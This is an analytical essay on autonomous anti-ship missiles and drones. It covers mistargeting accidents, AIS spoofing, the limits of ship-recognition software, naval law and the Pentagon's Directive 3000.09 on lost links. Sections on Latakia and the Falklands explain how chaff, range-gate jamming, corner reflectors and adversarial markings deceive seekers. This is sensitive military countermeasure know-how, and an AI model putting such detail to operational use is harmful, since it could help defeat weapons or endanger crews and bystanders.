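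The warhead did not explode, which probably saved the three injured crew members. The defence ministry said a fishing boat is too light for the impact to set off the warhead, according to the Taipei Times' *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (2016).

Most of the safeguards against a launch were in place, but the crew bypassed the limited number of connectors, the training mode and the rule that two people run such tests. There were almost no safeguards after launch. The ministry said the navy fits a self-destruct mechanism only for formal exercises, and public descriptions of the missile mention no datalink.

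A link with an abort command might well have saved the captain, but only if Kao himself had been allowed to use it. He knew within a second or so that something had gone wrong, but his superiors learned too late. The first telephone reports to the fleet's operations centre went out at 08:16, and the navy set up an emergency centre at 08:17, at about the moment of impact. An abort command works best for an accidental launch like this one, because Kao didn't have to know about the fishing boat to want to stop the missile. In a deliberate attack, the operator would have no such warning that something was wrong.

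A court sentenced Kao, Chen and the ship's weapons officer to between 14 months and two years in prison. According to the Taipei Times (2016), the navy promised to redesign the system to prevent accidental launches. Such a redesign would not stop a missile launched deliberately at a position from hitting the wrong ship there.

### A freighter off Hawaii

The seeker's role is easier to see in an accident on 12 December 1988, because the crew had chosen a real target. An F/A-18 from the carrier *Constellation* fired an unarmed Harpoon at an old hulk on the US Navy's missile range near Hawaii. The missile hit the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* instead and killed a crew member. The Navy said in a statement quoted by Deseret News (1988) that the missile had passed close enough to the freighter "for the missile's seeker to guide on it instead of the original target".

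Harpoon's radar could not tell a freighter from a hulk, so the crew had to rely on the sea being empty of other ships. The Navy had tried to ensure this by issuing a notice to mariners that closed several thousand square miles to merchant ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy blames the freighter for being in restricted waters. Its captain said he was following a course the Navy had given him and had been told 40 minutes before the impact that he was out of danger. A ship at 15 knots covers 10 nautical miles in that time. The human error was the range controllers' if the captain was right, and partly his if the Navy was. In both versions, somebody fired without knowing where the freighter was, and the seeker then locked onto the wrong one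 of two real ships.

### A freighter off Lebanon

In July 2006 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah fired C-802 radar-guided missiles at the Israeli corvette *Hanit*, about 16 km off the coast. One hit the corvette and killed four sailors. Another sank the *Moonlight*, a small Cambodian-flagged merchant ship. An Israeli admiral quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Sailor killed, three missing as Hizbullah, helped by Iran, fires missile* said the merchant ship was 60 km offshore with 12 Egyptians aboard.

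The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) dates the attack to 21 July. That must be wrong, since Globes (2006) published the findings of an Israeli inquiry on 20 July. A slide set by Admiralty Trilogy, a publisher of naval wargames, gives the date as 14 July, which fits better.

Those two American accounts also imply different mistakes. The Naval Institute's article suggests that Hezbollah fired the first missile high to distract the corvette's defences, and that this missile hit the merchant ship. If so, the crew sent a live missile out to sea without much concern for what lay beyond the corvette. In Admiralty Trilogy's account, the missile missed the *Hanit* and then locked on to the *Moonlight*, so the seeker's continued search was the more direct cause. If the merchant ship lay in roughly the same direction, the missile flew about 44 km past its target, which would take about two and a half minutes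 at 300 m/s. A limit on how far the missile could search would have prevented the sinking under either account.

None of the three accidents involved jamming. The missiles were designed without a link, or at least had none that anybody used. A weapon whose link an enemy has jammed is in the same situation after launch.

People with a clear view also hit the wrong vessel. In 1987 an American frigate in the Persian Gulf mistook an unarmed fishing skiff from the United Arab Emirates for an Iranian gunboat and fired on it, killing one of its crew, according to witnesses in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Error Alleged in Gulf Attack*. Human control doesn't guarantee correct identification, but it lets a navy act on other information people have, such as a radio call from the ship or a report from a patrol aircraft.

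### The traffic around Taiwan

The *Jagvivek* had strayed into an area closed to shipping, but the Taiwan Strait is one of the busiest waterways in the world. CSIS's ChinaPower project estimated that $2.45 trillion of goods, over a fifth of the world's maritime trade, passed through it in 2022. Bloomberg found that nearly half of all container ships used the Strait in the first seven months of that year.

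Fishing boats add far more vessels, and China can mass them. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that about 2,000 Chinese fishing boats had gathered in long parallel lines in the East China Sea on Christmas Day, and about 1,400 again two weeks later, in a formation more than 200 miles long. Tracking data show that the boats moved together, but not which ones belonged to the maritime militia and which had crews who were only following instructions.

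Larger civilian ships have a more direct military role. In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation that followed 12 civilian ferries and cargo ships through a landing exercise on China's southern coast that summer. Some of the cargo ships unloaded vehicles directly onto a beach. In December, photographs from Shanghai showed a container ship with what looked like 60 missile launch tubes in containers on its deck, along with radars and a short-range gun. The equipment may have been a mock-up, but even a mock-up shows how hard it is to tell from a ship's hull whether it can fight.

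### What ships broadcast about themselves

International rules require most large merchant ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio that broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, course and speed every 2 to 10 seconds while it is under way. It also broadcasts the ship's name, type and dimensions every six minutes. A weapon could receive these signals without transmitting anything, so AIS might seem to offer a way to spare merchant ships even when heavy jamming blocks the weapon's datalink to its operator.

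A low-flying missile is within range of a ship's mast antenna only for the last 34 km of its flight. At 900 km/h, it covers that distance in 136 seconds and has only a 38% chance of receiving the ship's type before impact. At the Hsiung Feng III's speed, the chance is about 14%. Designers could avoid this problem by storing a register of ships' identity numbers on the missile, because every position report includes the ship's number.

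The harder problem is trust, because AIS has no authentication and a receiver cannot check that a message is true. A crew can enter another ship's details or switch the transmitter off, which a master may lawfully do if he or she fears attack. The freighter that Taiwan suspected of damaging an undersea cable near Keelung in January 2025 was using two sets of identification equipment, with different names. Outsiders can also fake a ship's position. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer *Defender* approaching Sevastopol while webcams showed it moored in Odesa.

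If missiles spared every ship that broadcast a merchant identity over AIS, warships would have good reason to broadcast one. Missiles that attacked every ship without a signal would hit fishing boats with broken or missing transmitters. AIS is therefore reasonable evidence for holding fire in peacetime, when most crews have no reason to lie, but much weaker evidence in a war.

### How well software recognises ships

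Software can also identify a ship's type from images. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2015) published *VAIS*, an open collection of paired visible and infrared ship photographs, and tested how well software could sort them into six types: merchant, passenger, sailing, tug, medium and small. Averaged across the six types, accuracy was 87.4% by day and 61.0% at night, when the software had only infrared images.

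Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2015, so these figures are a poor guide to what a new seeker can do. The drop at night is more informative, because an infrared picture holds less detail than a daylight photograph, and better software cannot restore detail the sensor never recorded. The test also did not cover the military task of identifying whether a vessel is a warship.

Radar images also have limits. A 30 cm antenna, about the largest that fits in the nose of a Hsiung Feng III, has a beam roughly 0.1 radians wide at a wavelength of 3 cm. At 10 km the beam is about 1 km across, so a destroyer and a fishing boat each fill only a small part of it. A good radar can measure how far the echo spreads along the line of sight, which gives the ship's length if the missile approaches from ahead or astern, but only its width if the missile approaches from the side.

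Even with perfect pictures, software trained on a fixed set of ship types will assign an unfamiliar ship to one of them, unless its designers have added a "none of these" category. Identifying the type correctly may also lead to the wrong decision, because a ship correctly classified as a container ship could have missiles on its deck.

### Ten warships among 500 vessels

Even highly accurate software can flag more harmless ships than warships when most of the ships in an area are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 500 vessels are warships and that the software classifies both warships and other vessels correctly 95% of the time. On average, it flags 9.5 of the warships and 5% of the 490 others, which is 24.5. Only 28% of the 34 vessels it flags are warships.

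The table compares this case with others, all at 95% accuracy.

| Situation | Warships | Other vessels | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are warships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy strait | 10 | 490 | 9.5 | 24.5 | 28% |
| Same strait, two independent sensors that must agree | 10 | 490 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 88% |
| A fishing fleet the size of January 2026's | 10 | 1,400 | 9.5 | 70 | 12% |
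| Sea that most shipping has left | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |

With a single sensor, the software would reach 90% in the busy strait only if it mistook no more than about one harmless vessel in 460 for a warship. Adding a second sensor, as missiles such as LRASM do, looks easier, but the calculation assumes that the two sensors fail on different ships. That assumption is fair for fog, which blurs an infrared camera but hardly affects a radio receiver. However, a coast guard cutter with a military-style radar and a grey hull could cause both sensors to mistake it for a warship.

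Launching at a tracked ship reduces the risk of hitting the wrong one more than either sensor does, because the missile may then encounter two or three vessels rather than 500. Targets make up the smallest share of the vessels encountered when weapons are launched on a rough estimate of the fleet's position, as in Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan.

### When a civilian ship becomes a lawful target

Even if the software correctly identifies a vessel as a ferry, whether anyone may attack it depends on what the ferry is doing. Navies look for the rules in two manuals written by groups of experts, the San Remo Manual of 1994 and the Newport Manual of 2023, which the US Naval War College coordinated. Both set out what the experts take existing law to be, but neither is a treaty.

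An enemy warship is a lawful target because of what it is, even at anchor with its crew asleep, unless it has surrendered. An enemy merchant ship is normally a civilian object, but under both manuals it can lose that protection, mainly through its conduct. The left column of this table follows the San Remo Manual's list, and the right column shows what a missile's sensors could detect in each case.

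| Conduct that makes an enemy merchant ship a target | What a seeker could detect |
|---|---|
| Carrying troops or resupplying warships | Nothing, if the troops or supplies are below deck |
| Laying mines, cutting cables or similar acts of war | Perhaps slow speed and gear over the stern, as on a trawler |
| Helping the enemy gather intelligence | Radio transmissions, but not what they contain |
| Sailing in convoy with enemy warships | Its position near warships, if the seeker can recognise them |
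| Refusing an order to stop, or resisting a search | Nothing, since it would have to know that someone gave the order |
| Carrying weapons that could damage a warship | Launchers on deck, but not inside closed containers |

Neutral merchant ships have somewhat more protection. If a navy suspects one of carrying contraband or running a blockade, for example, it must first warn the ship, which a missile cannot do, and may attack only if the ship clearly refuses to stop.

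Small coastal fishing boats have special protection as long as they only fish. A militia boat that reports the position of an American destroyer loses that protection, but it may look just like the fishing boat beside it. If China formally brought its militia boats into the navy, some might become lawful targets because of their status rather than their conduct, depending on their documents, command arrangements and markings. Under the San Remo Manual, if it is unclear whether a protected vessel is helping the enemy's military action, attackers should presume that it isn't. The manual's ordinary rules on distinguishing targets also apply to missiles fired over the horizon.

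People can sometimes settle these questions before launch. If analysts have watched a ferry load armoured vehicles in port, an officer can designate that ferry, and a missile that finds it again carries out a lawful decision. A missile that searches for any ferry has no comparable information. The convoy rule comes closest to something a machine could apply, because it depends on position. In the last hours of a landing it might cover many of the civilian ships in the fleet, but a fishing boat that had strayed into the formation would not be part of the convoy.

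### Warships far from shipping

Naval planners can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a group of warships on the open ocean doesn't look like merchant traffic. It often sails faster than cargo ships, in formation and away from the shipping lanes, and it may use radars that no merchant ship carries. War also drives shipping away. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, commercial traffic to Ukraine's Black Sea ports stopped almost completely until an agreement let grain ships through that summer. If the sea were as empty as in the last row of the earlier table, a sensor that is right 95% of the time would be about as reliable as that figure suggests.

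The reply works best for an attack on a carrier group in the Philippine Sea, and fairly well for the first days of an invasion once neutral ships have left. It is weaker in a blockade, when merchant ships are still trying to get through and the blockading ships are there to stop them. An enemy fleet can also weaken it by turning off its military radars, as the *Midway* group did in 1982, or by bringing fishing boats along. Even without such deception, a warship's decoys can divert a missile into a nearby merchant ship, as probably happened to the *Atlantic Conveyor* in the Falklands War.

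The *Jagvivek* was in the kind of water assumed in the reply, on a range that the Navy had closed to shipping and was supervising. One accident isn't enough to estimate a rate, and the Harpoon's radar was far cruder than the LRASM's sensors. But the aircrew's side either didn't know the freighter was there or thought it had already left.

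## Decoys against missile seekers: Latakia in 1973 and the Falklands in 1982

The merchant ships in those accidents attracted missiles unintentionally, but in a war the fleet under attack will try to divert the missile to something else. If it succeeds, the missile no longer goes for the target a person chose before launch, and without a link it cannot send back any sign that something is wrong.

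### Eight missiles at Latakia

On the night of 6 October 1973, the first of the Yom Kippur War, five Israeli missile boats approached the Syrian port of Latakia. The Syrian boats' Soviet-made Styx missiles could fly about 25 nautical miles, twice as far as the Israelis' Gabriels, so the Syrians fired first. All eight of their missiles missed. The Israelis closed in and destroyed three missile boats, a torpedo boat and a minesweeper without losing anyone, according to Heller's *The Impact of Insignificance*.

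A simple radar seeker like the one in the Styx sends out pulses and works out the distance to a ship from the delay of the echo. Once it has locked on, it accepts only echoes that arrive within a short interval around the expected delay, called the range gate, and steers toward the strongest one. Nothing in it measures shape. The Israeli defences, which the CIA (1975) described in a study of the war, exploited this in several ways:

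- Distant chaff. When a missile was 10 to 15 km away, rockets scattered clouds of metal strips across its path. Each strip is half a radar wavelength long, so it reflects far more than its size suggests. At a wavelength of 3 cm, about 740,000 strips return the same echo as a boat with a radar cross-section of 100 square metres, and that much thin foil weighs less than 100 g.
- A smaller echo. The boats turned their bows toward the missile, and a coating on the front of the superstructure absorbed some of the radar energy.
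- Close chaff. A second launcher put a cloud just off to the side, inside the range gate. At roughly 300 m/s a Styx needs 33 to 50 seconds to cover the last 10 to 15 km. In that time a boat at 40 knots moves 700 to 1,000 m, while the chaff only drifts with the wind.
- Jamming. A transmitter on the boat sent false echoes. One way to do this is to copy each pulse and return it stronger and slightly later than the last. Every microsecond of delay makes the boat seem 150 m farther away, and the range gate follows the false echo until the real one is outside it.

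Counts of the Styx missiles fired during the whole war range from 47 to 55, and none hit an Israeli boat. The CIA's figures show that 11 of 13 Styx missiles fired before the war had hit, three of four at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967 and eight of nine in the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. At that rate, the chance of eight misses in a row would be about one in three million.

But the earlier targets were larger, and their crews were not expecting an attack. In 1970 Egypt fired four Styx missiles at the *Orit*, an Israeli fishing boat with no defences, and none hit it directly, though a near miss sank it. In 1973 the Egyptians and Syrians also fired from maximum range, which gave the Israelis the most time to react. Some of their misses would probably have happened even without chaff.

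Heller writes that the Israelis encouraged those long shots by launching chaff early, so the decoys affected the crews as well as the seekers. Solomon adds that the Syrian and Egyptian boats used up their missiles this way and were nearly helpless when the Israelis came within range.

All this depended on guessing correctly how the Styx worked. Rabinovich writes in *Navy* that Herut Tsemach, the naval officer who designed the system, had no Styx to examine and had to imagine what Soviet engineers had put in it. The Israeli navy guessed wrong in 2006, when a missile hit the corvette *Hanit*. The ship belonged to a class that carried more chaff and decoys for its size than any other warship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Naval officials said the day after the attack that nobody had set the ship's devices for that missile because intelligence did not know Hezbollah had such a weapon.

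### What the Exocets found behind the chaff

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets each fired an Exocet missile at the British carrier group. The missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the British landing. Twelve people aboard died, and the ship and nearly all its cargo were lost.

The fullest reconstruction is by Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* He had served as an officer on the ship, and he worked from the Board of Inquiry's report, ships' logs and witnesses. In his account:

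1. The pilots saw three ships on radar, a small one with two large ones behind it. They picked the largest, which was probably the carrier *Hermes*.
2. The missiles flew toward the stored position with their seekers off. The small ship, the frigate *Ambuscade*, detected them 22 miles away and fired chaff.
3. The seekers switched on about five miles from where *Hermes* should have been, and probably locked on to the chaff for a moment.
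4. The missiles flew through the cloud, lost their lock and searched again. Ahead were *Hermes*, bow-on and trailing chaff of its own, and the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which had no chaff launchers and was showing its side. At least one missile turned toward the container ship.

The container ship was supposed to turn its stern to the missiles by steering 130°, but *Hermes* ordered it onto 040°. Brooks suspects the message was garbled, because turning "port 40 degrees" from its course of 170° would have put it on 130°.

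Nobody disputes that the British fired chaff and that the missiles hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, but accounts differ on their original target. The missiles were heading for *Ambuscade* according to a Ministry of Defence paper written for Margaret Thatcher a week later and the memoir of Admiral Woodward, who commanded the group. The evidence that the seekers first locked on to chaff is weaker than the usual account suggests. The government told Parliament in 1983 only that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area (Hansard (1983)). This could also be true if the seekers never locked on to the chaff. The best evidence that a missile switched targets late comes from a lookout on *Hermes*, who saw one coming toward his ship before it turned away and hit *Atlantic Conveyor*. Some of the inquiry's witness statements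 are still closed.

In both accounts, a person chose a warship as the target, but the seeker locked onto a container ship after chaff or a turn hid the warship from the radar. A defending fleet can therefore cause a seeker that is meant to reacquire its original target to select a different one, without interfering with a datalink.

A tighter limit on the search area would not have saved the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was only about a mile from the carrier *Hermes*. The missiles were in the air for about two and a half minutes, and a carrier at 28 knots moves more than a mile in that time. Any area large enough to be sure of containing the carrier would probably have contained the container ship too. A seeker that recognised shapes might have distinguished the two ships.

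Five days later the Argentines fired their last air-launched Exocet. According to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*, chaff deceived that one too, and it fell into the sea.

### What Schulte counted

The standard record of such attacks is a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, collected the known firings from 1967 to 1992 and sorted the targets by what they could do and what they did:

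| Target | Missiles | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to defend itself, mostly merchant ships | 63 | 57.5 | 91% |
| Able to defend itself but did not | 38 | 26 | 68% |
| Defended itself | 121 | 32 | 26% |

(The half hit is the near miss that sank the *Orit*.)

Schulte also found that decoys, jamming and manoeuvre had defeated every missile that an alert crew used them against, while he could confirm only one case of a ship shooting down a missile.

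A few events account for much of the large differences between the rows. In the top row, 53 of the 63 missiles were Exocets fired in the Iran–Iraq war, and they account for 52 of the hits. Without them the rate is 55%. In the bottom row, 47 of the 89 misses were Styx missiles fired at one navy in one month, and leaving those out raises the rate to 43%. Schulte also saw a trend in the missiles' favour, because from the loss of HMS *Sheffield* in May 1982 onward they hit defended ships 45% of the time, or nine times out of 20. Five of those nine hits came from one action in 1988, when three American warships fired at a single Iranian patrol boat. Without those five hits the rate is 27%, about the same as in the whole record.

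Schulte's thesis counts the two Exocets of 25 May twice, as two misses against *Ambuscade* and as two hits on the *Atlantic Conveyor*. It does the same with four Israeli Gabriels that hit merchant ships in 1973, when Syrian missile boats were darting out from behind the merchant ships to fire. So of the 89 missiles that missed a defended ship, at least six, or about one in 15, hit some other ship. There may have been more, because Schulte was not trying to trace where the misses went. Because of this double counting, his perfect score for decoys includes the attack that destroyed the *Atlantic Conveyor*.

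The record shows fairly well that ships whose crews were alert and used their defences fared much better than ships whose crews did not. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy, engineers designed most of the systems in the record between the 1950s and the 1970s, so it can't show how a modern seeker would do against a modern decoy.

Later fighting has not filled that gap. In October 2016 the American destroyer *Mason*, under missile attack off Yemen, fired three interceptors and a Nulka, a rocket-borne decoy that hovers and imitates a ship's echo. The ship escaped, but public accounts don't establish whether the interceptors, the decoy or neither saved it. Since late 2023 American ships have shot down many Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea. The Navy's public tally in January 2025 listed about 200 interceptors of its two main types and some 160 rounds from deck guns, but no decoys.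 Outsiders can't tell whether crews used few decoys or the Navy prefers not to discuss them. A miss is also poor evidence that a decoy worked, because many Houthi missiles missed merchant ships that had no defences.

### Decoys for more than one sensor

Chaff blows away within minutes, and a radar that can measure a target's speed or length may reject it. Newer decoys imitate ships more closely.

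A floating reflector is the cheapest. Three metal plates at right angles send a radar pulse straight back where it came from, with a radar cross-section of up to

σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges at which the plates meet and λ is the wavelength. With edges of 1 m and a wavelength of 3 cm, this gives about 4,700 square metres, which is comparable to a warship. A radar that measures length would still see a point, so the defender needs several reflectors in a row. If China put such reflectors on militia fishing boats, each boat could look like a warship to a simple seeker, which would be a cheap way to protect the fleet and a very dangerous one for the crews.

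Active decoys record the seeker's pulses and play them back. Solomon describes digital versions that can make a radar detect realistic false ships in empty water, provided the defender knows enough about how that radar processes signals. Ships fire flares or clouds of hot particles against infrared cameras. This works better on a seeker that follows heat than on one that compares outlines, because a flare appears as a bright point rather than the long, warm shape of a hull.

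Changing a ship's outline is a much older method. Solomon notes that in the Second World War the Allies fitted tankers with false funnels to make them harder for German bomber crews to identify. In 2023 Russia painted the bow and stern of the frigate *Admiral Essen* black, apparently to make it look shorter. It has also painted ship silhouettes on quays, and in 2022 it placed barges with radar reflectors beside the Crimean Bridge. There is no good public evidence that any of this diverted a weapon. The paint was probably meant to fool people, since Ukrainian operators steer by video.

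Less is public about Chinese decoys. Satellite pictures from 2021 show full-size outlines of American warships in the Taklamakan desert, one of them on rails. The outlines appear to be targets for missile tests, and they would help China's engineers train a seeker to recognize American ships.

A seeker with several sensors makes deception more expensive, because the defender has to fool all of them at the same time and place. Solomon accordingly advises using several kinds of deception together. How much the extra sensor helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each of two sensors wrongly rejects the real ship 30% of the time and wrongly accepts a decoy 30% of the time, independently of the other:

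| Rule | Attacks the real ship | Attacks the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 49% | 9% |
| One sensor is enough | 91% | 51% |

Requiring agreement protects bystanders, but it also lets a warship escape by fooling only one sensor. A commander who badly needs hits will be tempted by the second rule.

### Stickers and stop signs

Markings on an object can make image-recognition software misidentify it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign that any driver would still have recognised. Their software classified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

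This applies only partly to ships. The researchers had full access to the software they were fooling, which a navy would not have unless it recovered a drone with a working computer. Such a recovery is quite possible when cheap drones are launched by the thousand. Stickers would also be far too small, because one pixel of the infrared camera in the earlier example covers 1.4 m at 10 km, so a pattern would have to be many metres across. A destroyer has room for that, but ordinary paint changes how a ship looks in daylight much more than how it looks to a thermal camera. The pattern would also have to work from every direction of attack, in changing light and spray.

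### Would a person have noticed?

An operator with live video would see that a floating reflector is not a ship and would not mistake a stop sign for anything else, which is an advantage of keeping the link. But this advantage depends on the video, and people who had only radar have a poor record against decoys.

In 1986 American forces fired six Harpoons at Libyan vessels and three missed, probably because the Libyans had created what Schulte calls "phantom targets". On the day the *Atlantic Conveyor* was hit, the carrier *Invincible* fired six anti-aircraft missiles that exploded near the flagship *Hermes*. Brooks thinks the crew was shooting at chaff from *Hermes*. Weapons and Warfare describes the Gabriel as steered by an operator on the launching boat, so a person may have guided even the Gabriels that hit merchant ships in 1973.

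A link therefore protects against decoys only if it can carry a picture and an operator has time to look at it. When the Exocets came out of *Ambuscade*'s chaff, the *Atlantic Conveyor* was two or three miles ahead, or 12 to 18 seconds away at their speed. Sending one compressed image over a slow link like CODE's takes eight seconds, which would have left an operator four to ten seconds to recognise a container ship and get an order back.

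A drone at 180 km/h would take more than a minute to cover the same distance, which is enough time to send a picture and receive an answer if the jamming allows it. If it doesn't, the designers have to decide in advance what the drone does after losing its target. It can target the next ship it finds, as the Exocets did, or it can crash into the sea, but then the enemy can defeat it with a few kilograms of foil. A slow drone can also circle back and look again from another side.

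## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and what it says about lost links

Directive 3000.09 limits what American designers can have a weapon do after it loses its link or its target. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in 2023, and only the 2012 version has a clause specifically about lost communications.

### The clause of 2012

The clause in the Department of Defense's 2012 text covered semi-autonomous weapons on or built into uncrewed platforms. They had to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone could keep chasing a landing craft its operator had selected after jamming cut the video, but if it lost that craft, it could not switch to the one beside it.

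The clause did not cover missiles fired from crewed ships or aircraft, which is how American forces launch LRASM. A drone that did not comply could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The 2023 text drops the clause. A semi-autonomous weapon now avoids the senior review if it has no mode "in which [it is] intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone programmed to pick a new target when the link fails has such a mode, so it still needs approval, and in most cases the two texts lead to the same result. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the old text, describes the new wording in *NOTEWORTHY* as a clarification that any autonomous mode triggers a review. His comment on that paragraph does not mention the missing clause.

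The 2023 wording did shift the focus from what the weapon does to what its makers intend. Under the 2012 clause, an official could arguably have refused to approve a drone through the ordinary channels if its tracker sometimes jumped to a similar vehicle when smoke hid the target, until engineers fixed the fault. Under the 2023 text, the jump is a failure, and the makers have to reduce such failures to an acceptable level. Under the definition of failure, which covers jamming and decoys, this does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon that dived into the sea whenever its link dropped would be the safest for bystanders, but the directive expressly does not require one.

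### Limits on time and area

Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive require weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version also required the weapon to finish its attack within a period consistent with the commander's intentions, and the 2023 version adds a limit on area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could choose an area of ten square miles or ten thousand.

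The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its set time and area to stop or get further input from an operator. Without a link, it can't get that input and must stop. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule for lost links, but it applies when the weapon reaches its time or area limit, not when it loses contact. A drone assigned to hunt for two hours in a set area of sea could lose contact in the first minute and still be allowed to hunt for the rest of the two hours.

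A lost link is more of a problem for defensive guns. Since 2023, an uncrewed boat may carry, without senior review, a gun that selects and fires at incoming drones or boats, provided that an operator supervises it. Supervision means that the operator can stop the shooting, but jamming may prevent the operator from doing so. The definition requires only that makers design the gun to allow this, so it is unclear whether the exemption still applies once the operator has lost contact with the boat.

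### What testing has to show

Weapons must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and since 2023 against "realistic and practicable countermeasures". For an anti-ship drone, that ought to include jamming, decoys and ships that sail silently. Testing once had to "ensure" that the weapon behaved as expected, but now it only has to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will, which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

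It is also a more realistic one, since no test can ensure how a weapon will behave in new situations. To show with 95% confidence that a missile picks the wrong ship in fewer than 1 in 100 attacks, testers need about 300 trials without an error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. LRASM's public record up to 2015 consists of three flights. Testers can run many more trials in simulation, but only against the decoys and ships that the programmers thought of. The directive doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

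### Three weapons and five orders

The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on its orders. The table applies the 2023 definitions to a small drone that follows a marked target, LRASM, and a loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack.

| Weapon and order | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone: keep following the landing craft the operator marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
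| LRASM: attack one particular cruiser in a group of five ships | Semi-autonomous | No |
| LRASM: attack any ship in that particular group | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Loitering drone: attack any landing ship in this box of sea | Autonomous | Yes |
| Loitering drone: attack the landing flotilla last seen in this box | Semi-autonomous, if the flotilla is still one group | Only if its makers also intend it to hunt by type |

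The directive is easy to apply to the marked landing craft, because losing the link doesn't change who chose it as the target. LRASM is harder to classify. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to search for and identify potential targets itself, as long as an operator decides which one to attack. The directive also allows fire-and-forget missiles, but that provision fits LRASM less well, because only the chosen targets are supposed to be in the seeker's view and a cruiser's escorts will usually be there too.

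"Any landing ship" is a type of target rather than a target group, and limiting the search to a set area does not change that. The loitering drone therefore needs approval before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. Among other things, they check its limits on time and area, the risk to anything that is not a target, the testing plans and the legal review.

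The deputy secretary can waive this process in urgent cases. The 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that exception, though another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

The term "target group" is least clear for the flotilla in the last row. Tan describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

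Ships also scatter, and two that part on opposite courses at 20 knots are 40 nautical miles (nm) apart after an hour. A drone that then finds one landing ship can match it to the flotilla only if it can recognise individual ships. Other vessels, such as an unseen fishing boat, may also have joined the group since the officer chose it. The directive requires a "discrete group" but does not define how a group stays discrete. This gap matters most for weapons launched on a rough estimate of a fleet's position, as in Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan.

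That plan also shows the limits of the directive, which binds the Pentagon but leaves Taiwan free to write its own rules for weapons it builds. The Pentagon's normal export reviews give it a say over American weapons sold to Taiwan.

### The dispute over LRASM

The Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" label exempts LRASM from senior review, so the argument about it is more than a quarrel over words.

Gubrud (2015), who favours a treaty against autonomous weapons, argues that the label hides a decision the missile makes. Its computer scores each ship against stored criteria, and the missile attacks if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be below complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. So even if an officer chose the cruiser, the machine decides that the object ahead is the cruiser. Gubrud would call any weapon autonomous once it needs no further human action to complete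 an attack. He would ban LRASM but exempt many older missiles by listing them.

Scharre and Michael Horowitz, then prominent defenders of the Pentagon's distinction, replied that the human's decision is what matters. They described a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". They pointed out that German torpedoes in the Second World War already homed on propeller noise and would also be autonomous weapons under Gubrud's test.

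Gubrud is right that the missile's decision is real. Suppose its software rejects a wrong ship 95% of the time and four ships besides the cruiser are in view. The chance that at least one of the four passes as a match is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, if the errors are independent. But his definition puts a missile looking for one known cruiser in the same class as a drone looking for anything that resembles a warship. The drone has many more ways to kill people no officer had considered, and a rule that treats both alike would give navies no reason to prefer the missile. The Pentagon's distinction is more useful here, provided someone checks which orders the weapon can accept.

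Outsiders can't check that, because it depends on the mission data. If the Pentagon intends LRASM to attack any destroyer the missile finds, then the missile has an autonomous mode and needs the review. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

### Judgment exercised hours before impact

If the last human decision comes at launch, "appropriate levels of human judgment" has to describe what a person knew at that moment. American officials have deliberately left the phrase open to interpretation. Tan cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. In a monograph on these weapons, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and to define judgment throughout the attack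 process.

Before launch, an officer can judge whether the fleet is hostile, whether sinking it is worth the risk and which other ships are near. Some of this knowledge lasts. A warship seen leaving a Chinese naval base will still be a Chinese warship tomorrow. What the officer knows about neutral traffic expires after roughly

T = D / v

where D is the distance from the edge of the target area to the nearest neutral ship and v is that ship's speed. Say that a patrol aircraft finds no neutral ship in a box of sea or within 30 nm of it. At 15 knots, a freighter just beyond that ring needs two hours to reach the box. A 100-knot drone launched from 80 km away arrives after 26 minutes and can hunt for about an hour and a half before the officer's picture is out of date.

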